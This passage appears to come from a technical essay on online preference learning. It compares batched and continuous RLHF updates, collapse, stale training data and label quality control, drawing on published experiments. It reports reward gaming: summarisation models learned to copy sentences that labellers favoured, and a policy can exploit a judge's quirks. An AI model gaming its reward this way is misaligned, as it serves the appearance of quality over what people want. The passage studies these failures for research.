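for every $n$ at once, where $\theta^*$ are the true weights. The norm on the left counts errors more heavily in directions with more evidence, so the bound forces the error in a direction to shrink as judgements about it accumulate. Compared with an earlier guarantee for refitting, theirs improves by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where $\kappa$ is the largest possible value of $1/(q(1-q))$. This is 4 for an evenly split question and about 100 for one on which 99% of people agree, so the improvement can be considerable.

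The proof requires that people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, that scores are linear in the features, and that the features never change. It allows for noisy votes, but a bias that all judges share would become part of $\theta^*$. The researchers note that in practice the features may change during training. If the rest of the network were also trained, the curvature from older comparisons would describe features that no longer exist.

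To test the method, they took features from the last layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta, and trained on UltraFeedback, the dataset with GPT-4's labels. In one experiment, each method could use only 6,400 comparisons, chosen either at random or by how uncertain the model was about them:

| Choice of comparisons | Training | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Refit to all the data | 69.5% | 4,876 seconds |
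| Most uncertain | Refit to all the data | 69.8% | 4,982 seconds |
| Random | One pass | 69.0% | 1,456 seconds |
| Most uncertain | One pass | 70.4% | 1,489 seconds |

One-pass training was more than three times as fast as refitting. Its accuracy was half a point lower with random comparisons and 0.6 points higher with the most uncertain ones. The results varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points over five runs, so the two methods performed about equally well.

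Even this experiment did not update after every comparison. It used gradient batches of 8, and a larger experiment with 30,000 comparisons used batches of 32. The program also approximated the curvature-weighted step to avoid storing the full matrix. The theory covers a batch of one, and the experiment shows that the approximation works on features from a real language model, but nobody has yet shown that it works on such features with a batch of one and human judges.

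Even with a one-pass reward model, the policy still has to be updated. After each judgement, it could learn from the reward model's scores for many new answers, which would give a much less noisy gradient than a direct DPO step. But each policy update would still change weights that all answers share, and the curvature matrix would not protect those weights because it covers only the reward model's last layer.

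## Learning from the model's own latest answers

A reward model can keep up with a stream of comparisons, but the contents of that stream depend on the policy. In online preference learning, the policy writes two answers, a judge picks one, the optimizer updates the weights, and the updated policy writes the next pair. Each update therefore changes the data for later updates, whereas an update on a fixed dataset leaves the remaining comparisons unchanged.

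The weights now affect training in two ways, through the loss and through the answers that reach the judges. The usual gradient covers only the effect through the loss. In their online version of DPO, Guo and colleagues treat the two answers and the choice between them as constants when computing the gradient. Each step therefore aims to reduce the loss on the current pair without accounting for how the update will change the policy's later answers.

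### Why fresh answers help

Suppose half of the policy's answers about wool recommend a hot wash, and judges compare 10,000 pairs of answers from this version. Training on them soon makes the hot wash rare, and the remaining comparisons that involve it are then of little further use. Meanwhile, the policy may have started recommending, say, bleach, which ruins wool. If no answer in the dataset mentions bleach, nothing in it corrects this. If judges compare the policy's latest answers instead, bleach turns up in the next few pairs and they can reject it.

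Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches between a fixed dataset and the policy being trained. The dataset may come from a different model, so it doesn't fit the policy even at the start, and the policy moves further from it during training. They used DPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarize posts, once on a fixed set of human comparisons (offline) and once on its own latest answers, which a larger PaLM 2 judged (online). The offline run's win rate against the starting model dropped sharply around step 3,500, which they attribute to overfitting. The online run kept improving and overtook it after 4,000 steps. When people compared the best model from each run, they preferred the online model's summaries in 64% of cases and the offline model's in 8%, with ties in the rest.

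Both runs used gradient batches of 128, so their size can't explain the difference. But besides the age of the answers, the runs also differed in who labelled them: people labelled the fixed dataset, and a language model labelled the fresh pairs. At 128 pairs per step, the online run had also used about 512,000 judgements by step 4,000, far more than most projects could collect from people.

### How the loop can amplify an error

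The loop can also make a mistake harder to correct. Suppose the policy has only two possible answers about the jumper and gives the cold-water one probability $\pi$. Two independently sampled answers differ with probability $2\pi(1-\pi)$. At $\pi = 0.5$, half of all pairs differ. If a run of misread comparisons pushes $\pi$ down to 0.01, only about 2% do, and nearly all the others consist of two hot-water answers. Even if every judge prefers cold water, few will be shown that answer. A fixed dataset doesn't have this problem, because it contains the same comparisons whatever the policy does.

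A reward model adds a second loop. It learns from judgements on the policy's answers, and its scores then determine what the policy learns to write. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this arrangement. Let $J(\theta, \phi)$ be the policy's objective and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the reward-model weights that best fit judgements on the policy's current answers. The full gradient has two terms:

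$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

Standard RLHF uses only the first, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second accounts for how the policy's answers will change the reward model when it next trains.

Including the second term amounts to training the policy on a corrected score. For a reward model that learns scores directly instead of from comparisons, a simplified form of the correction is $-(r - U)\,\|\nabla_\phi r\|^2$, where $r$ is the answer's current score and $U$ is its true value. Overrated answers get a penalty, because training the reward model on them would lower their scores, and underrated answers get a bonus. Without the correction, the policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates, and those answers then fill the reward model's next round of training data.

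If judges see the overrated answers, retraining a flexible enough reward model may correct the scores of those answers. Gauthier and colleagues found failures particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent the true values. In their simulation, each answer was a point in a ten-dimensional space with one best location, and the reward model learned from the 50 most recent samples, five of them new in each round. The uncorrected policy approached the best location and then drifted away, while the corrected policy reached it. But the correction used the true values, which nobody has for real answers.

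They therefore also tried estimating the reward model's error from how its predictions changed between two successive versions. They ran 500 rounds on Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights, with another language model as the judge. A third model compared the results on 817 questions. The version with access to the judge's true preferences beat standard training in 63% of the comparisons that weren't ties. The version with estimated errors won 242, lost 201 and tied 374, a small advantage. The test compared finished models, so it doesn't show whether the model given standard training had got worse during training.

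### Sixty-four choices at a time

Asghari and colleagues ran the loop for much longer, with small feedback batches and a larger model. They used Google's Gemma model with 9 billion weights and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Each variant of the experiment went through the prompts once to collect choices, in 3,125 batches of 64.

The judge was a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both answers and chose between them at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so it sometimes picked the lower-scoring answer, as people do. Unlike human choices, its choices had independent errors and fitted the Bradley-Terry model exactly. The same judge produced the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit its quirks would also appear to improve.

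The experiment compared four procedures:

| Variant | Who writes the answers for judging | How training proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting policy, for all choices | Fits one reward model, then trains the policy against it |
| Periodic | A new version every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices | Restarts both models and trains them on all choices so far |
| Online | A new version every 64 choices | Adjusts both models a little after each batch |
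| Uncertainty-guided | A new version every 64 choices | As online, but also selects the most informative pairs |

The periodic variant improves as its rounds get shorter, but restarting then takes much more computation. The reward model processes about 14,000 batches in total, counting repeats, when each round is 400 batches long, and would process about 4.9 million if each round were a single batch. The online variant avoids this extra computation because it continues from the current weights.

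In each online cycle, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the judge compares two answers per prompt, chosen at random. The reward model takes one step on these 64 choices. The policy then takes a step on two pairs per prompt: the judged pair, and the pair made up of the answers the reward model scored highest and lowest. Next, the policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 further prompts and takes another step on two pairs per prompt, without new judgements. Each cycle therefore trains the policy on 256 pairs, of which the judge has compared 64.

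### The policy update, term by term

For an ordered pair of answers $y$ and $y'$, the policy moves in the direction

$$\Big(p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<\ell})\big)$$

Here $p_\phi$ is the reward model's probability that $y$ wins. If it exceeds one half, the first term makes $y$ more likely. Otherwise, ignoring $\epsilon$, the term makes $y$ less likely. The policy never learns directly from the judge's choice. When the reward model gives both answers about the same probability of winning, the signal is close to zero, whereas a direct method would move the policy towards whichever answer the judge picked. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, and their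 best attempt beat offline training somewhat but was not competitive with the full method.

The second term restrains the policy. At every position $\ell$ in the answer, it compares the policy's probabilities for the next token with those of an anchor, a second copy of the policy with weights $\bar\theta$. Because the anchor comes first in the divergence, the penalty is largest when the policy has nearly dropped a token that the anchor still considers likely. After each cycle, the anchor moves a little towards the policy:

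$$\bar\theta_{t+1} = \mu\,\bar\theta_t + (1-\mu)\,\theta_{t+1}$$

The constant $\mu$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\mu = 0.99$, for example, each new version contributes 1% to the anchor, and a policy that moved steadily in one direction would end up 99 cycles ahead of it. A fixed reference, as in DPO, penalises the total distance from the starting model, while a moving anchor penalises recent movement. The policy can therefore go as far as the judgements take it, but is penalised more for moving quickly. The anchor can't stop a slow drift in a bad direction, because it eventually follows the policy.

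### Collapse and the positive nudge

The small constant $\epsilon$ in the first term prevents a failure that Asghari and colleagues observed in earlier online algorithms, which improved for some number of batches and then got steadily worse. They call this "tanking", and others call it collapse. When this happened, the policy was learning from 64 fresh choices per cycle, and each step combined 128 pairs. Batching alone therefore doesn't prevent collapse, because averaging can't remove a drift that most comparisons share.

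One remedy is to save checkpoints of the policy during training and go back to one from before the collapse. Another is to lower the learning rate, but this only delayed the collapse. Both remedies produced a weaker policy than adding $\epsilon$, which the paper calls an affirmative nudge.

A related experiment suggests why a lower learning rate may delay the problem without solving it. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights on mathematics problems that a program could mark. When the policy that wrote the solutions was replaced by the latest version only every 32 updates, training collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, after 64 at half that rate, and after 320 at $10^{-7}$. In each case, the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates was $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$. They attribute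 this to Adam, which makes all steps about equally long, so that a policy drifting in a consistent direction covers a distance proportional to this product. On their account, the policy collapses once it leaves the region where the training signal is reliable, which takes more updates when the steps are smaller.

The learning rate does matter if it is low enough to stop the drift. At $8 \times 10^{-8}$, the 3-billion-weight model was still stable after about 1,400 updates, well past the 400 that the formula predicts. A run that improves for a long time at a reduced learning rate may therefore be stable, or it may not have collapsed yet. The collapse times agree closely partly because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to the nearest replacement of the policy. The answers in these runs were also older than those in the Gemma experiment, so the two kinds of collapse may have different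 causes.

What the nudge adds is easiest to see when the update processes a pair in both orders, as it does here. Leaving out the anchor, the two contributions sum to

$$\big(p_\phi - \tfrac12\big)\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')\big] + \epsilon\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) + \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')\big]$$

The first bracket, as in DPO, moves the model towards one answer and away from the other. The second raises the probability of both. If the reward model gives $y$ a 70% chance of being preferred and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the signals change from $+0.20$ and $-0.20$ to $+0.25$ and $-0.15$. The nudge works against the likelihood displacement described earlier, in which the preferred answer loses probability along with the rejected one.

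Asghari and colleagues present the nudge as a practical fix without a theory of why it works, but their sampling method suggests a partial explanation. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over answers drawn from the policy's full distribution is zero, so a constant bonus would have no effect on average. But in the experiment, the policy chose each token from only the five most likely. The average is then the gradient of $\log S$, summed over the positions in the answer, where $S$ is the combined probability of the five tokens at each position. If this is right, the nudge continually moves probability back from unlikely tokens to likely ones. This is at most part of the explanation, because the calculation ignores that the experiment favoured high- and low-scoring answers when forming pairs.

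### A tenfold saving and a thousandfold projection

The fourth variant chooses which answers to show the judge. It adds 100 small networks to the reward model, increasing the number of weights by under 5%, and each network predicts the outcome slightly differently. Sixteen answers to a prompt make 120 possible pairs, and the system picks the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. For a prompt asking whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would use some judgements on pairs like the first, from which the reward model would learn almost nothing.

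With fewer than 20,000 choices, this variant matched what offline training achieved with 200,000. This tenfold reduction came from the combination of fresh answers, incremental updates, the nudge and the selection of pairs. The online variant without selection also did much better than offline training. But the experiment did not vary the feedback batch size while keeping everything else fixed, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from updating every 64 choices, or whether updating after every choice would have reduced the number further.

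The paper's headline figure of 1,000 is a projection. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to the win rate $w$ after $n$ choices, once for the offline variant and once for the uncertainty-guided one:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

The constant $a$ is the number of choices at which the fitted win rate is 50%, and $b$ sets how fast the remaining shortfall shrinks. They extend both curves and predict that a million choices with the uncertainty-guided variant would match a billion with offline training, which is 5,000 times as many as the offline data covers. For the saving in choices to grow from tenfold at 20,000 to a thousandfold at a million, $b$ has to be about 2.2 times as large for the guided variant as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at a million choices would be about 230-fold. The projection also assumes that neither curve levels off and that the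 guided variant doesn't collapse.

### A dialogue model that swung back and forth

Large feedback batches can also cause instability. In a 2016 dialogue study, Li and colleagues trained a small network to answer questions about short stories ("Where is Mary?") and films. A simulated teacher replied to every answer and rewarded half of the correct ones. The researchers measured batch size as the number of conversations between updates. When the network made a single pass over each batch before updating the version that talked to the teacher, its accuracy hardly depended on batch size.

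They then took the batch to the other extreme. The network answered a whole dataset of questions, trained on the replies until it stopped improving, and only then answered a new set. One method, reward-based imitation, learned to repeat the answers that had earned a reward, and its accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.98 over six rounds. Another, forward prediction, ignored the rewards and learned to predict what the teacher would say in response to an answer. It swung between near-perfect and very poor accuracy:

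| Method | Round 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward prediction | 0.99 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| With balanced feedback | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| With 25% random answers | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| With 50% random answers | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

After the third round, the network answered almost everything correctly, so almost all the teacher's replies were positive. With too few negative examples to learn from, the network learned to predict the same reply whatever the answer. As a result, it did badly in the fourth round. Its mistakes there drew plenty of negative replies, and training on those restored its accuracy in the fifth.

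Balancing the training data between kinds of reply stopped the swings. Making the network answer at random half of the time also stopped them, because wrong answers then kept appearing in the data. Answering at random a quarter of the time was not enough on this task. Combining forward prediction with imitation also worked.

In the small-batch runs, reward-based imitation could get stuck on a few answers unless the network sometimes tried random ones. With dataset-sized batches it didn't need random answers, probably because the first batch came from an untrained network and contained a wide variety of answers. A large batch can preserve variety that a quickly adapting policy would lose, but it also delays any correction until the next dataset is complete. However, the researchers changed the amount of training per batch along with batch size, so the swings can't be attributed to size alone.

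In a test with real people, Li and colleagues collected written feedback on 10,000 answers from one version of the network. Training on this feedback and on rewards for known correct answers raised accuracy from 0.33 to 0.44. They ran only one round, so the network never learned from feedback on its updated answers. The network also chose from a list of candidate answers and was very small by current standards, so the finding about batch size may not hold for models that write their own text.

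### How old the answers can be

A judge's choice between two answers remains correct after the policy changes, but the policy may no longer give those answers. Engineers have studied this staleness mainly because language models write slowly, and processors sit idle if training has to wait for every answer. Asynchronous systems let one group of processors write new answers while another trains on slightly older ones.

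Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how old a model's answers can be before training on them gets worse results, in *Asynchronous RLHF*. They trained a model with 410 million weights to summarize posts, and a reward model judged the summaries. Each version of the policy wrote enough answers for $N$ optimizer steps of 512 samples each, with $N$ ranging from 1 to 64. At $N = 64$, the feedback batch held 32,768 samples, and only four versions of the policy wrote all the answers in a run.

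With proximal policy optimization, the win rate fell as $N$ rose, but $N = 1$ and $N = 2$ gave similar results. The stale runs followed the same trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but progressed along it more slowly. DPO on regularly refreshed answers was the most robust of the methods tested, and the only one that still learned a reasonable amount at $N = 64$. Staleness also did less harm to larger policies, up to the largest tested, with 2.8 billion weights, but a larger reward model did not reduce the harm.

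They then used a Llama model with 8 billion weights to compare training on fresh answers with asynchronous training on answers one step old. Each version won 57.2% of comparisons with human-written answers, as judged by GPT-4o, but the asynchronous one took 38% less time. They also tried taking two or three training steps on each batch, which could use the time that processors would otherwise spend waiting for slow human labels. The extra steps raised the win rate for a given number of samples in the two smaller models, but also moved those models further from their starting point.

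How stale an answer is depends on the learning rate as well as the number of updates since it was written, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further in each update. Song and colleagues replace the policy that writes the answers every $S$ updates. They show that, under certain smoothness conditions, the error from stale answers grows at most in proportion to $S\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Their experiments fit this. At a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-7}$, training was stable with $S = 8$ and collapsed with $S = 16$ and $S = 32$. With the learning rate halved to $10^{-7}$, it was stable at both 8 and 16.

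Safeguards can extend the limit a long way. Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, used one version of the policy to write enough solutions to mathematics problems for 1,024 updates. Standard training ignores a token once its probability has moved more than about 20% from its original value in the direction of the update. With solutions this old, that rule excluded so many tokens that learning stalled. With a much looser rule, the policy learned quickly and then collapsed.

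Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to low-scoring answers that training had repeatedly pushed down. Once the policy had made one token in such an answer extremely unlikely, training kept lowering the probability of everything after it. If the old answer read "Soak the jumper in boiling water, then rinse it gently", training would keep making the rinsing advice less likely long after the policy had stopped mentioning boiling water. Excluding the text after the extremely unlikely tokens prevented collapse, while excluding only the tokens themselves did not. With a rule that drops the whole answer once a token becomes that unlikely, the new method matched or beat standard training on four of five models and ran about 1.5 times as fast on average. The result may also help explain the positive nudge, which weakens every downward push, though nobody seems to have tested this.

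Other methods keep old answers but adjust their influence, usually with the importance ratio, which is an answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. Multiplying an update by this ratio makes old answers count in proportion to how often the current policy would write them. But if each token in a 200-token answer has become 2% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 52, and a single answer can dominate a batch. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) identifies such large ratios as a source of gradient noise and limits their effect. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that staleness varies greatly within a batch, so one fixed limit is too tight for most tokens or too loose for the oldest. It tightens the limit only for the oldest tokens.

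With corrections of this kind, training on stale answers has come close to matching training on fresh ones. *GAC* (2026) reports that an 8-billion-weight model averaged 53.7% on reasoning tests at a staleness of 16 updates, against 53.8% with fresh answers. At 32 updates, uncorrected training collapsed, while the corrected version stayed stable. *COPC* (2026) reports that its gains persist at 64 updates, with training 1.7 times as fast as the synchronous version. Most of these experiments used automatically checked mathematics or reasoning problems, where rewards are far less noisy than a person's preferences.

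With human judges, the delay would also arise at a different stage. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates updates made while the policy is still writing an answer from those made while the finished answer waits for training. A person needs time to read two answers, so most of the staleness would build up during the wait. If 64 people judge at once and the optimizer takes a step after each judgement, a typical comparison will be about 63 updates old when it arrives, even though the system never collects a batch.

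If each step is a sixty-fourth of the size of a batch step, those 63 updates together move the policy about as far as one step on a batch of 64. By Song and colleagues' measure, the comparison is then about as stale as one that arrives a single batch step late, a delay that made little difference in Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments. With Adam, the learning rate usually falls by less than the batch size does, so the policy could move further during the wait.

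## The argument for batching, premise by premise

When many people judge at once, some delay is unavoidable. Batching adds more delay on purpose, and the usual argument for it has five premises:

1. One judgement is weak evidence.
2. Acting on it at once lets an error shape later data before anyone can check it.
3. Such errors are hard to undo.
4. A batch allows developers to average the judgements, check them and test the result first.
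5. The delay costs little.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-2

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) recommended batching after its authors tried the alternative. They trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights on four tasks: continuing a passage of fiction cheerfully, continuing it with vivid description, summarizing Reddit posts and summarizing news articles. Labellers hired through Scale AI saw four outputs at a time and picked the best.

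These choices trained a reward model and never changed the policy directly. The policy learned from the reward model's scores, using PPO on two million outputs. In the offline version, people judged only outputs from the starting model. In the online version, they also judged the current policy's outputs while it trained, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times. Each retraining started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far.

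Even the online version collected many judgements between updates. Of its 60,000 labels, up to about 3,200 arrived between retrainings, and the system kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers. For summaries, the reward model used a gradient batch of 32, and each policy batch held 512 outputs.

To compare the finished models, three labellers judged each of 1,024 passages or articles, and the majority decided:

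| Task | Labels per model | Online preferred | Offline preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

The paper's introduction gives 71% instead of 64% for the Reddit summaries. With either figure, online collection seemed to help with summaries, and it made no clear difference to style.

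The choice of articles adds only about 1.5 points of sampling error to these percentages, but differences between training runs could add much more. Ziegler and colleagues could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers, so they warn that the online model's lead on ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, may be "largely noise". The human comparisons have the same weakness. On Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time. Online collection came out ahead on both kinds of summary, which is some reassurance.

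Despite these results, the team decided against online collection for future work, for three reasons. The software was complicated, because labelling, reward-model training and policy training all ran together and a bug in any of them broke the whole process. Experiments were hard to debug, because the team could not change one part while holding the others fixed, and often had to switch to offline training to find a fault. Quality control was also difficult. Scale had to rework its checks to return labels quickly, and by the time it identified a poor labeller, the reward model might already have learned from their labels. The team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had ended.

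Ziegler and colleagues say that online collection made quality control harder, and that this is why they failed to catch and penalise copying by their summarisation models. The models trained on 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The labellers liked this, and preferred the model's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. Checking whether a sentence appears in the article is also much faster than judging a paraphrase.

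They recommended a middle course in which developers would collect a batch of judgements on the starting policy, train the reward model, and then train the policy while the reward model stays frozen. Developers would then collect the next batch on the new policy and repeat. The longer wait between updates would leave time for quality control, and developers could still retrain the reward model on every label collected so far.

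Their experiment did not test this schedule. Even the offline labels came from the fast-turnaround process, because the team had initially expected online collection to be crucial. The comparison therefore measures the value of fresh answers, but not what slower, more careful labelling would add.

### One judgement is weak evidence

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) gives two examples from OpenAI's later summarization data. Labellers split 11 to 11 on one pair of summaries and were unanimous on another. A single vote looks the same in both cases, so one vote isn't enough to distinguish a general preference from an even split.

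But weak evidence can still be useful. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the researchers tried removing the comparisons that labellers felt least confident about. These improved the reward model less than confident ones did, but including them was still better than leaving them out. The team also usually collected only one label per comparison, so that the same effort would cover more comparisons. Projects that collect large batches therefore also often rely on a single vote per question.

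Noise may also matter less for a pretrained language model than for an agent that learns from scratch. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that pretraining has already concentrated the probability on a few plausible tokens at each step, which makes destructively large updates unlikely. They varied a setting in PPO that reduces noise but adds bias, and the noisiest, least biased setting earned the highest reward. REINFORCE, a simpler and in theory noisier algorithm, had win rates 3.2 to 20.3% higher than PPO's. These experiments used a reward model's scores, which are much more consistent than individual people's judgements, so they don't show that a policy would tolerate raw human votes equally well.

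It's true that a single judgement is weak evidence, but this doesn't by itself favour batches. Weak evidence calls for a small change, which a developer can make by lowering the learning rate. Many small steps then average the judgements much as a batch does. However, a learning rate that suits most comparisons may still be too high for an unusually sensitive pair of answers.

### Errors that shape later data

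The experience with Scale supports the second premise. Scale mixed test questions, on which several trusted labellers had agreed, into ordinary work and dropped people who did badly on them. Detecting careless labellers this way takes time. Suppose a good labeller gives the expected answer to 80% of test questions and a careless one to 65%. The 15-point shortfall is twice the typical random error only after about 40 test questions. If one question in ten is a test, the careless labeller has supplied about 360 real judgements by then, and a system that updates after every judgement has already used them all.

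A changing policy makes such tests even weaker. At the start, the test questions and the real ones contained outputs from the same model, so labellers could not tell them apart. As the policy changed, its outputs began to look different from those in the old test questions, so a labeller could in principle take care over the tests and rush the rest. Between batches, developers can write new test questions using the latest policy.

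A single misread comparison is less of a threat than a preference many labellers share. If each update is small, the next judge sees almost the same answers, and errors in different directions partly cancel. Copying spread because many labellers favoured it. Batching their judgements would have taught the reward model the same preference, unless somebody had read the summaries between batches and changed the instructions. A program could also have counted copied sentences during the online run.

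Developers can also check judgements without batching the updates. They could hold each judgement for a day, drop it if its author fails the tests, and then apply the remaining judgements one per optimizer step. The comparisons would be older by the time they were used.

The second premise therefore holds for errors that many judgements share, such as a careless labeller's habits or a gap in the instructions. It gives developers a reason to delay using judgements until someone has checked them, but not a reason to combine their gradients.

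### Undoing a mistake

If a developer finds a bad judgement after the model has trained on it, they can't simply subtract its update from the weights, because later gradients were computed at the altered weights and later judges saw answers written by the altered policy. If the judgement is still in a batch that hasn't been used for training, the developer only has to delete its row from a file.

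Saving copies of the model, called checkpoints, and keeping a log of the judgements solves much of this problem. The developer can restore a checkpoint from before the mistaken judgement and repeat the later updates without it. The later judgements remain valid, although the repaired model might not have written exactly the answers that were compared. To resume training with Adam, a checkpoint must hold the weights and two running averages for each weight, which take 12 bytes per weight at full precision. For a model with 8 billion weights, that is 96 gigabytes. Saving a checkpoint after every judgement would take 960 terabytes over 10,000 judgements. Saving one after every 500 would take less than 2 terabytes, and the program could reconstruct the versions in between from the log.

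Undoing a mistake is easier still with a reward model. The GPT-2 experiment and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* both retrained the reward model on all the labels, so a deleted label has no effect on the next version. Developers then have to retrain the policy from an earlier checkpoint, which takes computing time but no further human work.

Neither remedy helps until somebody notices the problem. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the penalty for moving away from the original model, so the text stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only after it had finished.

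The mistake had no lasting effect on their later models, because they could discard the run. A service that releases each update immediately can restore its weights too, but it can't withdraw advice that users have already followed. A developer who tests the model before each release can also go back to the last version that passed, whereas after a long series of untested updates, no version is obviously safe to restore. Developers can also guard against people who give misleading feedback on purpose by limiting any one person's influence and inspecting the result before release.

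The third premise is therefore mostly wrong about weights if the developer keeps good records. It is right about the effects on users, but those depend on how often the developer releases a new version. The developer can update an internal copy of the policy after every judgement while the public uses last month's tested version.

### What developers can do with a batch

Small steps can also average judgements, so the fourth premise depends mainly on checking and testing. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the sequel to the GPT-2 experiment, provides the best evidence for checking. Its researchers switched entirely to large batches and at the same time worked more closely with the labellers.

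During paid training, new labellers sometimes learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Before comparing two summaries, labellers wrote down what each seemed to mean without seeing the original post, which exposed ambiguities they might otherwise have missed. The researchers drew 10 to 20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool so that they could measure agreement and discuss disputed cases. They also ran a chat room and office hours, and dismissed the weakest labellers.

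Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time, a difference within the margin of error. In the earlier GPT-2 experiment, according to its appendix, two researchers picked the same best output of four about 61% of the time, but a researcher and a labeller did so only 38 to 44% of the time. The rates can't be compared directly between the two experiments, because choosing among four options is harder than choosing between two, but in the later one researchers agreed with labellers about as often as with each other.

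It's impossible to tell how much of this came from batching, because the closer contact with labellers began at the same time. Much of that contact would also work with continuous updates. For example, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* describes checking for drift in labellers' standards by repeatedly asking them to compare the same two sources of summaries, an early model and the human references. This check doesn't require the policy to stay fixed. Developers can also select labellers before training begins. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes a team of about 40 contractors chosen partly by a screening test for sensitivity and skill at spotting harmful outputs.

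The researchers had little success cleaning the data after collecting it. Their attempt to drop low-confidence labels failed, and leaving out labellers with poor agreement rates did not improve the reward model. Discussion seems to have helped more. The researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, against 65 to 80% otherwise. That difference may partly reflect people persuading each other, but a waiting period at least makes such discussions possible.

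Developers also need an interval for testing, because a single small update changes the win rate too little for a human test to detect. A win rate estimated from 1,000 human comparisons has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so it can reliably show only changes of roughly three points or more. Testing every update this way would also take 1,000 judgements to check the effect of one. Developers therefore have to let many updates accumulate before running a human test. Each update can still use a single judgement, as long as developers wait for the test before releasing the model.

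Continuous collection has one advantage for monitoring, because people see the current policy's outputs while it trains. After the accident with the reversed sign, Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the cord that any worker in a Toyota factory can pull to stop the production line. It would have let any labeller who noticed the outputs turning explicit halt the run. On their batched schedule, the policy trains against a frozen reward model with no labeller watching, so the same bug might go unnoticed until the next batch.

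Batching thus makes careful quality control easier but doesn't guarantee it. Ziegler and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues' dialogue study as reaching similar conclusions about batching, but Li and colleagues found that both schedules worked and chose batches for convenience.

### What the delay costs

If training pauses while people spend a week labelling the current policy's answers, those answers are still current at the end of the week. They become outdated as the optimizer takes steps on them, so the disadvantage of a large batch depends on how far the policy moves before anyone collects new answers.

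Some experiments suggest that a model can move a fair distance from the copy that wrote its training answers and still learn well from them. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights using DPO. They varied the number of optimizer steps between updates to the copy that wrote the answers. On a set of mathematics problems, offline training, which never updated the copy, reached 53.7% accuracy. The runs that did update it all reached between 57.2% and 58.9%, including one that updated it only every 100 steps.

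On general instructions, where a reward model ranked the answers, freshness mattered more. Win rates on AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a language model acts as judge, were as follows:

| Answers come from | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The starting model only | 53.2% |
| A copy refreshed every 10 steps | 81.6% |
| A copy refreshed every 5 steps | 78.7% |
| The latest model | 83.1% |

Nearly all of the benefit came from refreshing the answers at all. The results for 5 and 10 steps are in the opposite order from what we would expect, which suggests that differences of a few points don't mean much here.

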